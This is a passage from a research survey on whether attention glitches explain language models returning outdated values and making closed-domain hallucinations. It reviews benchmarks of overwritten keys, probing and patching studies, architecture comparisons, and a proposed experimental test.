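In a 2025 talk, Liu and colleagues reported that, on ten trials, GPT-4o got about 50 percent of flip-flop questions right, the same as random guessing, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 got about 90 percent. With so few trials, GPT-4o's true accuracy could be anywhere from 19 to 81 percent, and o1's from 55 to nearly 100.

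### Many updates to the same key

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, ran a much larger test. The prompt is a stream of pairs like "visual art: Pollock" and, later, "visual art: Basquiat", and the model has to give the latest value of each key. (These keys are labels, unrelated to the keys in attention.) For each key, its own updates are the writes and the updates to other keys are the ignores. The values come from lists of 400 words, so guessing almost never works.

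The main experiment updated each of 46 keys 3 to 400 times, in random order, so the longest prompts contained 18,400 updates. The models ranged from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion weights and included versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Testing ended in May 2025.

Accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of updates doubled. Medium-sized models started with perfect accuracy, but with 400 updates per key, all but one scored zero. The largest models declined more slowly. A model's officially supported context length made no detectable difference.

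When a key had been updated only a few times, the models' wrong answers were usually values from just before the latest update. With more updates, they came from much further back. At the highest update counts, models often returned words that weren't in the key's history at all, and many of the other errors were values from the first few updates.

Longer prompts could have caused these results, so Wang and Sun also kept the prompt length constant. Each stream had 46 keys with 125 or 350 updates each, and only the number of keys in the question varied. Llama 4 Maverick was almost 100 percent correct when asked about two keys and less than 5 percent correct when asked about all 46. Neither prompt length nor the number of outdated values per key can explain that difference, because neither changed. A flip-flop read retrieves one value, so it corresponds to the easy end of this experiment.

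Telling the models to forget the earlier updates raised accuracy by less than 10 points, and the errors then clustered around the position of the instruction. Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a fake exchange, 120 updates before the end, in which a user asked for the current values and the assistant gave them. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well on 150 updates as it normally did on 30 to 45. The model apparently treated everything before the exchange as a finished task.

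A closer relative of the flip-flop task uses one key at a time. In *Compress and Forget*, Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati (2026) repeatedly changed one attribute of a named person, such as their mood or occupation, in prompts of at most a few hundred tokens. Qwen2.5-7B was at least 96 percent accurate up to 32 updates and 81 percent accurate at 64. Its accuracy at 64 fell to 68.3 percent after they compressed its weights to 4 bits each, a common way to make models cheaper to run. The same compression lowered the model's average accuracy across all conditions in the study by only about one point. Most of the conditions were easy, so the average obscures the errors on the hard ones, as it does for the ordinary flip-flop test set.

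### The first value and the latest value

If models simply lose track of long lists, they should find the first value of a key about as hard to recall as the latest. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested this on 39 models with the same kind of stream, again with 46 keys. Each key took between 3 and 300 values. The average accuracies were:

| Question | 3 values per key | 300 values per key |
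|---|---|---|
| First value | 94% | 25% |
| Latest value | 94% | 3% |

In all 39 models, older values interfered more with recalling the latest value than newer values did with recalling the first. People usually show the opposite pattern in comparable memory experiments.

The size of the gap varied widely, though. Chattaraj and Raj combine each model's accuracy across all the list lengths into a score with a maximum of about 188. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 on first values and 170 on latest values. GPT-5 scored 186 and 99, and o1 scored 186 and 22. A model that got everything right with 3 values per key and nothing right with 10 or more would score 22. Oddly, o1 could recall the first of 300 values almost perfectly but could not recall the last of 10. The way the test handled reasoning models may have contributed.

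Chattaraj and Raj conclude that more than 97 percent of wrong retrievals carried no sign of uncertainty. When a model got the latest value wrong, it gave an older value of the same key 56.1 percent of the time and no value at all 42.5 percent of the time. Only 8.6 percent of the answers missing a latest value included an explicit refusal, and none of those missing a first value did. Refusals therefore make up about 2.4 percent of all errors, which leaves the 97 percent, so that figure seems to count blank answers as errors without a warning. A user would notice a blank but not an outdated value given as current, and outdated values make up a little over half of the wrong answers about latest values.

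Chattaraj and Raj also found almost no invented values (0.2 percent of these errors), whereas Wang and Sun saw them become common at high loads. The studies also disagree about model size. Wang and Sun found that larger models resisted old values better, but Chattaraj and Raj found no significant relationship. Wang and Sun measured this only on open models, whose sizes are known, while Chattaraj and Raj had to estimate the sizes of proprietary models. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that the link was weaker in their sample because it contained more mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

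### Recent models on plain overwrites

The main results of both studies come from streams with 46 keys. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, ask about a single value. In their hardest version, a conversation of 384 exchanges keeps changing one record, such as which locker a parcel is in, and a later message mentions an old value and marks it as obsolete. For comparison, they also replaced the earlier writes with neutral text, so that the conversation had the same number of messages but nothing to overwrite. The results with 256 old values, on 36 scenarios, were:

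| Model | Current value | Old value | Correct without overwrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 32 | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34 | 2 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 | 0 | 36 |

GPT-4o's failure here can't be due to conversation length, since it got every comparison prompt right. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors at this load or the smaller ones. A model that gives 36 correct answers out of 36 could still have a true error rate as high as 8 percent.

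GPT-5 got a perfect score in the test by Guo and colleagues but 99 out of 188 in the test by Chattaraj and Raj. Guo and colleagues asked for one value and let GPT-5 reason at a medium setting, while Chattaraj and Raj used 46 keys and counted GPT-5 among the models that don't reason by default. Either difference could have affected the scores.

Weaker models have trouble even when there are far fewer old values. In *When Old Facts Return* (2026), accuracy on 130 questions was 95.4 percent when the context gave only the current value. It fell to 84.6 percent when the context said that the value "was A; is now B", and nearly all the wrong answers gave the old value. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) tested eight open models on pairs of dialogues that differ only in a final cue about which of two values now applies. The models got both dialogues right in 2.7 to 72.1 percent of the pairs,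 and the larger models generally did better.

The closest thing to a flip-flop test from late 2026 is *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, whose benchmark includes variables that a program overwrites with new values. Various Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on these. They did much worse on long sequences in which a new value depends on old ones, and their scores fell to nearly zero on the hardest problems. Open pretrained models, including two versions of Olmo 3 7B, handled constants well but did clearly worse once the variables could change. Nobody seems to have published results for the newest models on the sparse and dense flip-flop strings.

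### Chains of dependent operations

Guo and colleagues found failures in stronger models when each operation depends on the ones before it. Their logs describe 16 slots, each holding a parcel or a software build. Each operation moves the contents of two, three or four slots in a cycle, and some operations don't count because they were aborted or happened in a test environment. After 2,048 operations, the model has to give the contents of one slot. It gets the starting contents, the rules and the complete log, but no tools.

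GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Nine of Opus's other responses hit the limit of 128,000 output tokens, and the remaining 13 named something the slot had held earlier. Both models got all 40 right when the prompt listed the final contents.

The task isn't a flip-flop, although the 13 wrong answers look like stale reads. In a flip-flop, each write replaces the stored value, so a model that finds the last write can ignore everything before it. Here, finding the last operation on a slot only gives the model the next slot to look up. In one of its published mistakes, Opus correctly traced the item backward in writing through 210 moves, then picked the wrong slot from a cycle of four.

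At that rate, a full trace takes roughly 280 moves. Opus got 18 of its 31 completed answers right, or 58 percent. If each move has the same independent chance of going wrong, a failure rate of 0.2 percent per move is enough to produce that score. So the poor results on chains are compatible with very reliable single lookups, because small error rates compound over many moves.

In a smaller experiment, some operations took effect only if a later line confirmed them. Opus got 12 of 17 right, compared with 16 of 17 when each effect appeared in the log where it happened. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance.

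Some long tasks with changing information cause models little trouble. Guo and colleagues also had four reasoning models book venues or schedule sessions under requirements that changed and were sometimes withdrawn. Each model found the best option in 88 to 95 of 96 cases, and the failures were unusable or missing answers rather than bad decisions.

*GlobeBench* (2026) tests GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in any of these studies. In this benchmark, language models simulate an environment over hundreds of turns. Some questions are audits, which depend on a state the model has had to track and use formulas that may appear 720 turns earlier. GPT-6 Astra failed 20 of 76 such audits. In a published example, the answer starts from a wrongly tracked number, and all the later steps follow correctly from it. These audits combine remembering, updating and calculating, so they provide little evidence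 about overwriting on its own.

### What written reasoning repairs

The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. Wang and Sun compared four pairs of models with and without reasoning, and it helped in only one pair. Guo and colleagues found that a single sentence of reasoning improved Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on short prompts with up to eight old values, but GPT-4o still returned old values in 32 of 36 cases when the prompt had 256 of them.

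Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, studied what the reasoning does. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, archive log files without touching any that were locked. Occasionally a background process locked or unlocked a file and announced which file had changed, but not its new state. The model could always work out the state from the history in its prompt.

When Qwen3-8B had to act immediately, 22.8 percent of its attempts to move or delete a log file were on a locked one. When it could reason first, the figure was about 2 percent. It stayed that low even when the researchers deleted the reasoning after every turn, so the benefit came mainly from reasoning just before each action, not from being able to consult earlier reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with filler of the same length didn't help, and neither did an accurate table of which files were locked.

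Old notes could even do harm. In one experiment, an earlier note correctly described a file as unlocked, but the file was later locked, which made the note an outdated write. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases with its notes in the prompt and in 10 of 75 without them.

Fresh reasoning reduced the 31 errors only to 21. In all 21, the file's lock had flipped before, and the model concluded in its reasoning that the file was unlocked. Mouseli and Moayedi suspected that the model was confusing the new announcement with an earlier one, so they numbered the announcements. In a rerun, this halved the errors, from 26 to 13. Reasoning therefore seems to make the model look at recent events, but it can still pick the wrong one. A flipped lock's new state depends on its old one, unlike an overwritten value, so these error rates don't carry over directly to flip-flops.

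### What a wrong answer can't establish

In the synthetic experiments, researchers know what the network trained on, so they can tell that a sparse string is rare in its training data. Nobody outside the companies that train large language models can tell how rare the prompts in these tests are, and possibly nobody inside them can either. Liu and colleagues point out that it's impossible to quantify how close their light-switch stories are to a language model's training data, and that models can fail on them for reasons unrelated to attention glitches. A stream of 13,800 interleaved updates to 46 keys is probably unlike nearly all the text a model has seen.

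Wording also greatly affects accuracy. In one test by Guo and colleagues, a user mentioned an old preference again shortly before the question, and Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly 12 percent of the time. When the user said explicitly that this was an earlier choice, its accuracy rose to 62.5 percent, and GPT-4o's rose from 80 to 98.5 percent. Many of the original errors may have been reasonable readings of an ambiguous message, since a person who mentions an old preference may have gone back to it.

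A wrong answer also doesn't identify attention as the cause. A model could return an outdated value because several old writes outweighed the latest one in the softmax, but also because of its feedforward layers or a habit from training. Chattaraj and Raj say that they came up with their attention explanation after the results and haven't tested it. Guo and colleagues ran experiments inside some open models, which is the kind of evidence needed to identify the cause.

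The state-tracking benchmark gives a reason for caution about blaming softmax attention alone. Among models trained directly on its tasks, those with recurrent layers kept working on much longer sequences of overwrites. But every architecture among the pretrained models it tested got worse on overwriting, including the hybrids, which one might expect to avoid the problem if softmax attention were the only cause.

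Finally, these tests are too small to detect the rare errors that define an attention glitch. The sparse flip-flop set has more than 350,000 reads, while the best recent models answered only 36 questions at each load. An error rate of one in a thousand would almost certainly go unnoticed. GPT-5 would have to answer about 3,000 questions on plain overwrites without a mistake before we could be confident that its error rate on them is below 0.1 percent.

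## Do attention glitches explain closed-domain hallucinations?

Language models sometimes return outdated values. In 2023, Liu and colleagues proposed a possible cause. They hypothesized that language models contain internal parts that work like flip-flops, that these parts sometimes fail because the training data didn't cover enough cases, and that the failures cause a non-negligible share of the models' reasoning errors. They wrote that confirming or refuting this was "far outside the scope" of their paper.

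The paper attributes "(some of)" the closed-domain hallucinations to attention glitches in its summary, and "a non-negligible portion" of reasoning errors to them in its conclusion. A single hallucination caused by a glitch would make the weaker claim true, so only the stronger one is worth testing.

Neither version covers invented facts about the world, which Liu and colleagues say may have nothing to do with attention glitches. Some evidence supports this separation. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) compared Pythia, which uses attention, with Mamba, which is recurrent. Both models have 2.8 billion weights and learned from the same text. Each answered only 3 of 200 obscure factual questions correctly, and both gave wrong answers to the same 182. Scores this low could hide a small effect of attention, but no architecture lets a model retrieve a fact it never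 learned.

### Lost carries in long addition

Liu and colleagues illustrate the idea with long addition, where the carry works like the stored bit and a column that adds up to 9 works like an ignore instruction. A language model writes the answer from left to right, but the first digit can depend on the last column. For example, 4999 + 5000 is 9999, but 4999 + 5001 is 10000. The model therefore has to work out the carries before it writes anything.

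They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 six additions. GPT-4 got the four shorter ones right and both 16-digit ones wrong. One of its wrong answers was to 9991999919909993 + 6109199190990097:

| | Answer |
|---|---|
| Correct | `16101199110900090` |
| GPT-4 | `16101199100890090` |

GPT-4's answer differs from the correct sum in three digits. Dropping the carry at two points produces exactly that answer, and both points come right after a column that adds up to 9. A flip-flop that loses its bit after an ignore instruction would make this kind of mistake.

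A lost carry can't explain the other wrong answer. GPT-4's answer to 5101611078665398 + 8969499832688802 ended in 196 instead of 200, so its last digit was wrong even though no carry enters the last column.

Liu and colleagues describe these examples as cherry-picked. They searched for failures, last checked GPT-4 in May 2023, and couldn't rule out that a better prompt would have produced correct answers. The examples show that the models' addition was unreliable, but not how often it failed or why.

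### Four claims in one hypothesis

The hypothesis combines four claims:

1. Language models contain parts that do the job of a flip-flop, perhaps with more values or a different rule for choosing among them.
2. These parts fail on inputs that are rare in the training data.
3. The failure changes the model's answer.
4. Such failures make up a non-negligible share of closed-domain errors.

If any of these claims is false, so is the hypothesis. They are much harder to test in a language model than in the flip-flop experiments, where the whole network was trained on a single task. In a language model, the flip-flop would be a small component, and researchers would first have to find it and work out what its inputs and outputs mean.

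### Do language models contain flip-flops?

The quotation-mark circuit described earlier looks up a stored bit, but nothing overwrites it. Tang and colleagues come closer to testing for a flip-flop, using prompts in which objects are put into boxes and taken out again.

Linear probes are simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal vectors. In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the last word of the prompt predicted whether an object was in the box being asked about with nearly 90 percent accuracy, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Probes trained to predict which box each object was in stayed below 30 percent, compared with about 12 percent for guessing. This supports the finding that the model gathers the information it needs only when it reaches the question.

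The models wait for the question, which is compatible with the hypothesis because a transformer that solves the flip-flop task also retrieves the latest write only when it reaches a read. Their rule for removals is a bigger problem for the hypothesis. They tag a removed object, and the tag counts against that object in every box. To check that the tag matters, Tang and colleagues erased it from the object's vector, and the model started listing the removed object again.

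They then wrote prompts on which such a rule should fail. In one type, the hat is in Box 3 and the prompt says to remove the hat from Box 0. CodeLlama-13B wrongly left the hat out of Box 3 in 84 percent of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49 percent. In another type, an object leaves one box and later goes into another. CodeLlama-13B left it out in 62 percent of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in only 1 percent.

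These closed-domain errors have a known internal cause. The models learned a rule that gives the right answer as long as each object appears only once, which is different from a flip-flop that occasionally fails. The distinction isn't sharp, though, since a flip-flop transformer whose attention drifts has also learned a rule that only works on common strings. Llama's 1 percent suggests that larger models may have something closer to real overwriting, but Tang and colleagues didn't trace how Llama handles repeated objects.

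### Do the failures come from rare inputs?

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models with 2 to 3 billion weights retrieve a distant value from the prompt. In one task, the prompt sets KEY1 to a word such as "apple" and KEY2 to another word, with filler between and after them, then asks for KEY1. In the other, the prompt gives one key three values in turn and asks for the first. The filler repeats a wrong answer 12 times as a decoy.

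Both tasks test the broader skill of retrieving one exact item from the context, but neither is a flip-flop task. The correct value is always the earliest one, so a preference for recent tokens hurts, whereas it helps on flip-flop strings.

On the KEY1 task, Qwen2.5-3B was 99.9 percent accurate with 128 tokens of filler, 10.7 percent with 256 and 0.3 percent with 512. Its accuracy collapsed, whereas the flip-flop transformers made scattered errors. Gemma-2-2B, which is slightly smaller and also uses softmax attention, was 99.5 percent accurate with 256 tokens. So softmax attention alone doesn't determine where a model fails. Differences in training data could explain the gap, but nobody has counted how often such patterns occur in either model's training text, so the claim about rare inputs is untested for these models.

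### A failed lookup or a later failure?

Karim and colleagues argue that the models often find the right value and then fail to use it. They looked at cases where Qwen2.5-3B answered with a wrong word from the list of about 50 candidates, and trained a probe on the final-layer vector at the last position. At 256 tokens, the probe identified the correct word in 74 percent of these cases, compared with 2 percent by chance.

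Information moves between positions only through attention, so if the correct word can be read from the last position, some attention head must have brought it there. This rules out a complete lookup failure in most of these cases, but not a partial one. One head might fetch the correct word while another fetches the decoy more strongly, and a probe can tell the two apart if the network encodes them even slightly differently.

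At 512 tokens, the probe's accuracy fell to 39 percent, and the model answered none of the questions correctly. Lookup failures may therefore account for more of the errors at longer distances. The probe could also be failing to detect words that are present, since it was trained on only about 400 examples.

To find the component responsible, Karim and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differed only in their filler. The model answered correctly with random filler and incorrectly with decoys. The researchers copied one component's output from the successful run into the failing run and measured how much of the correct word's lead over the decoy came back. The best single attention layer restored 18 percent of the lead in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 23 percent in Llama-3.2-3B and 36 percent in Gemma-2-2B. Removing one head from Gemma increased the correct word's lead, and removing another reduced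 it.

For feedforward layers near the end of the network, the figure was often negative, as low as −20 percent in Qwen. Karim and colleagues conclude that these layers corrupt the answer, but a negative figure means that the feedforward output from the successful run made the failing run worse. This suggests that the late layers make the correct word less likely even when the model succeeds, so the negative figures are weak evidence that these layers cause the failures. The attention results are better evidence of a cause, because the attention output from the successful run improved the failing run.

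Karim and colleagues also tried restating the correct value every 128 tokens. At 1,024 tokens, this raised Qwen2.5-3B from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. The reminders bring the value closer and add more copies of it, so they would help whether the model couldn't attend to a value that far back or gave more weight to the decoy. They designed two controls, one with irrelevant reminders in the same format and one with reminders of the wrong value, but didn't report results for either.

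On balance, the evidence at 256 tokens suggests that the model failed to choose correctly between values it had already retrieved. This failure still counts as a glitch under Liu and colleagues' broad definition, but it fits less well with the narrower idea that a head attends to the wrong place.

### Attention patterns that accompany errors

Other studies look for signs of hallucination in attention weights without changing the model. *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-2-7B on 5,000 questions about films, supplying facts from a database that included the ones it needed. The study measured how much attention the model gave to the facts that link the question to the correct answer, compared with the other facts.

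Attention to the needed facts was slightly higher when the answer was wrong, whereas a simple lookup failure would make it lower. The correlation between this attention and errors had a magnitude of only 0.05, so it accounts for about 0.25 percent of the variation. A second measure, how closely the model's internal vectors matched the supplied facts, predicted errors slightly better, with a correlation of 0.15.

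Li and colleagues attribute the second measure to the feedforward layers, but the vectors come from near the end of the network and include what attention has added. The attention measure averages over all heads, so a failure in a few of them could go unnoticed. They describe their analysis as observational.

van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measured how concentrated each head's attention is:

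D = log T − H(α),

where T is the number of positions and H(α) is the entropy of the attention weights. With four positions, D is 0 if the weights are equal and about 1.39 if one position has all the weight. A classifier then used the values from all heads to predict whether an answer was correct. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one about 84 percent of the time.

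Attention was extremely concentrated more often for wrong answers than for correct ones. If anything, this looks more like confident attention to the wrong token than like dilution. But TriviaQA questions are about the world, so the model has no supplied text from which to retrieve the answer.

The signal could also plausibly arise without attention causing any errors, because a question about an obscure person might produce both unusual attention and a wrong answer. Van Dijk found that the classifier scored 77 percent using only attention over the question, before the model had written any of its answer. Removing the 50 most influential heads from the classifier's data didn't lower its accuracy, but those heads stayed active in the model, so this doesn't test their effect on the answers. He says the study doesn't establish a causal relationship.

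### How large is the share?

None of these studies measures what share of closed-domain errors comes from glitches. Comparing architectures gives indirect evidence, because small recurrent networks can solve the flip-flop task perfectly. If glitches cause many closed-domain errors, recurrent language models should make fewer of them than transformers.

*Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2024) tested attention-based, recurrent and mixed models on a large set of hallucination tasks. Neither attention-based models nor those with recurrent layers hallucinated more often overall.

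Differences in training data could hide an effect, so they also changed one model, LLaMA3-8B. They replaced a quarter or half of its attention layers with Mamba layers and trained the new layers. For comparison, they reset the same share of attention layers and trained those again. These are the scores out of 100 for faithfulness, which measures whether the output sticks to the supplied text or instructions:

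| Layers changed | Mamba layers | Retrained attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, before instruction tuning | 35.7 | 31.4 |
| 25%, after | 35.9 | 35.7 |
| 50%, before instruction tuning | 34.3 | 30.3 |
| 50%, after | 34.5 | 34.8 |

The Mamba layers gave an advantage of about four points, which disappeared once both models had learned to follow instructions. Training therefore seems able to remove any disadvantage of attention on these tasks. The test isn't sensitive to flip-flop errors, though, because the tasks range from summarizing to following instructions, and the altered models kept at least half of their original attention layers.

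Sadi and colleagues found a difference in the opposite direction. They hid a false statement, such as one giving Sydney as the capital of Australia, among true ones in texts of 9 or 31 lines. They used two worked examples to tell the model to answer only from the text. They count repeating the falsehood as an error, but it's the correct answer by the closed-domain standard. Pythia-2.8B repeated it in 650 of 666 cases and Mamba-2.8B in 566. The 1.4-billion-weight versions repeated it in 648 and 186 cases, respectively.

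Recurrent models made more closed-domain errors than attention-based models trained on the same text. This doesn't contradict the flip-flop results. A recurrent network can easily carry the one bit that a flip-flop task requires, but nothing in the test texts gets overwritten, so here it has to keep every fact that a question might concern in a state of fixed size. If most closed-domain errors resemble the ones in this test, replacing attention wouldn't reduce them.

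### Rival explanations

According to Sadi and colleagues, Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that hallucination follows from the statistics of pretraining and persists because evaluations reward guessing over abstaining. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. The argument is a strong explanation for why models invent answers when the supplied text doesn't contain one, and it also explains why they present doubtful answers without a warning. It is weaker where the text does contain the answer, because the reward for guessing doesn't explain why the model failed to use it.

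A model might also retrieve the right value but answer with a memorized fact instead. With the longer texts, Mamba-2.8B gave its own answer instead of the planted one in 21.6 percent of cases, compared with 4.2 percent for Pythia-2.8B. The models did this most when the true answer was a strong association, such as Jane Austen for *Pride and Prejudice*. Huang and colleagues found the opposite pattern on MemoTrap, where the model must end a well-known proverb in an unusual way. The recurrent FalconMamba scored 58.8 and the attention-based Falcon 38.9. Those two models were trained differently, so the matched comparison by Sadi and colleagues is better evidence about architecture, but it covers only small models without instruction tuning.

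Errors can also build on earlier errors. Sadi and colleagues collected 111 answers in which a model stated a wrong fact and then elaborated on it. When they replaced the wrong fact with the correct one and let the model continue, the share of answers with further errors fell from 92.5 to 48.1 percent. Substituting a different wrong fact reduced further errors about as much. When asked the 111 questions again separately, the models answered only 2 correctly, so most of the initial errors weren't lapses on facts the models could otherwise produce.

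The questions were about world facts, but the same process could occur with a supplied document. One failed lookup early in a summary might then lead to several false sentences, so the share of errors due to glitches would depend on whether researchers count all of them or only the first.

### An experiment that would test the hypothesis

Liu and colleagues suggest training language models on flip-flop sequences or analyzing their internal mechanisms. A test of the whole hypothesis needs both, along with a sample of ordinary errors. It could use a model whose weights and training text are public:

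1. **Collect errors.** Ask the model about real documents in which some facts change, such as meeting notes or developing news stories. Have people mark answers that contradict the document or add to it, until there are 1,000 errors. If glitches cause 10 percent of them, the margin of error is about 2 points.
2. **Find the lookup heads.** Use separate questions that the model gets right. Change a value in the document, and identify the heads that carry the change to the answer. Using correct answers for this keeps researchers from picking heads because they happen to explain the errors.
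3. **Repair the lookup.** Rerun each error with these heads attending to the correct passage as strongly as they do in successful cases, and change nothing else.
4. **Run controls.** Point the same heads at an irrelevant passage. Also apply the repair to errors with a known different cause, such as a planted conflict with a famous fact. Directing a head to the right passage practically hands the model the answer, so it may fix some errors that a faulty lookup didn't cause.
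5. **Test for rarity.** Count how often similar gaps and numbers of updates occur in the training text. Then train one copy of the model on extra examples of the rare patterns and another on the same amount of ordinary text.

The researchers should decide in advance what share of errors counts as non-negligible, for example 10 percent. The hypothesis would pass if the repair fixed at least that share beyond what the controls fixed, those errors involved patterns that are rare in the training text, and the extra examples removed many of them. It would fail if the heads were already attending to the correct passage in nearly all the errors, or if the repair fixed only 1 or 2 percent.

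Researchers could test the rival explanations on the same 1,000 errors. Replacing famous names with invented ones would remove conflicts with memorized facts. Rewarding the model for saying that the document doesn't contain the answer would reduce its incentive to guess. Correcting the first false sentence would show how many later ones depend on it. Some errors will probably respond to more than one of these changes, so the shares of errors attributed to each explanation could add up to more than 100 percent.
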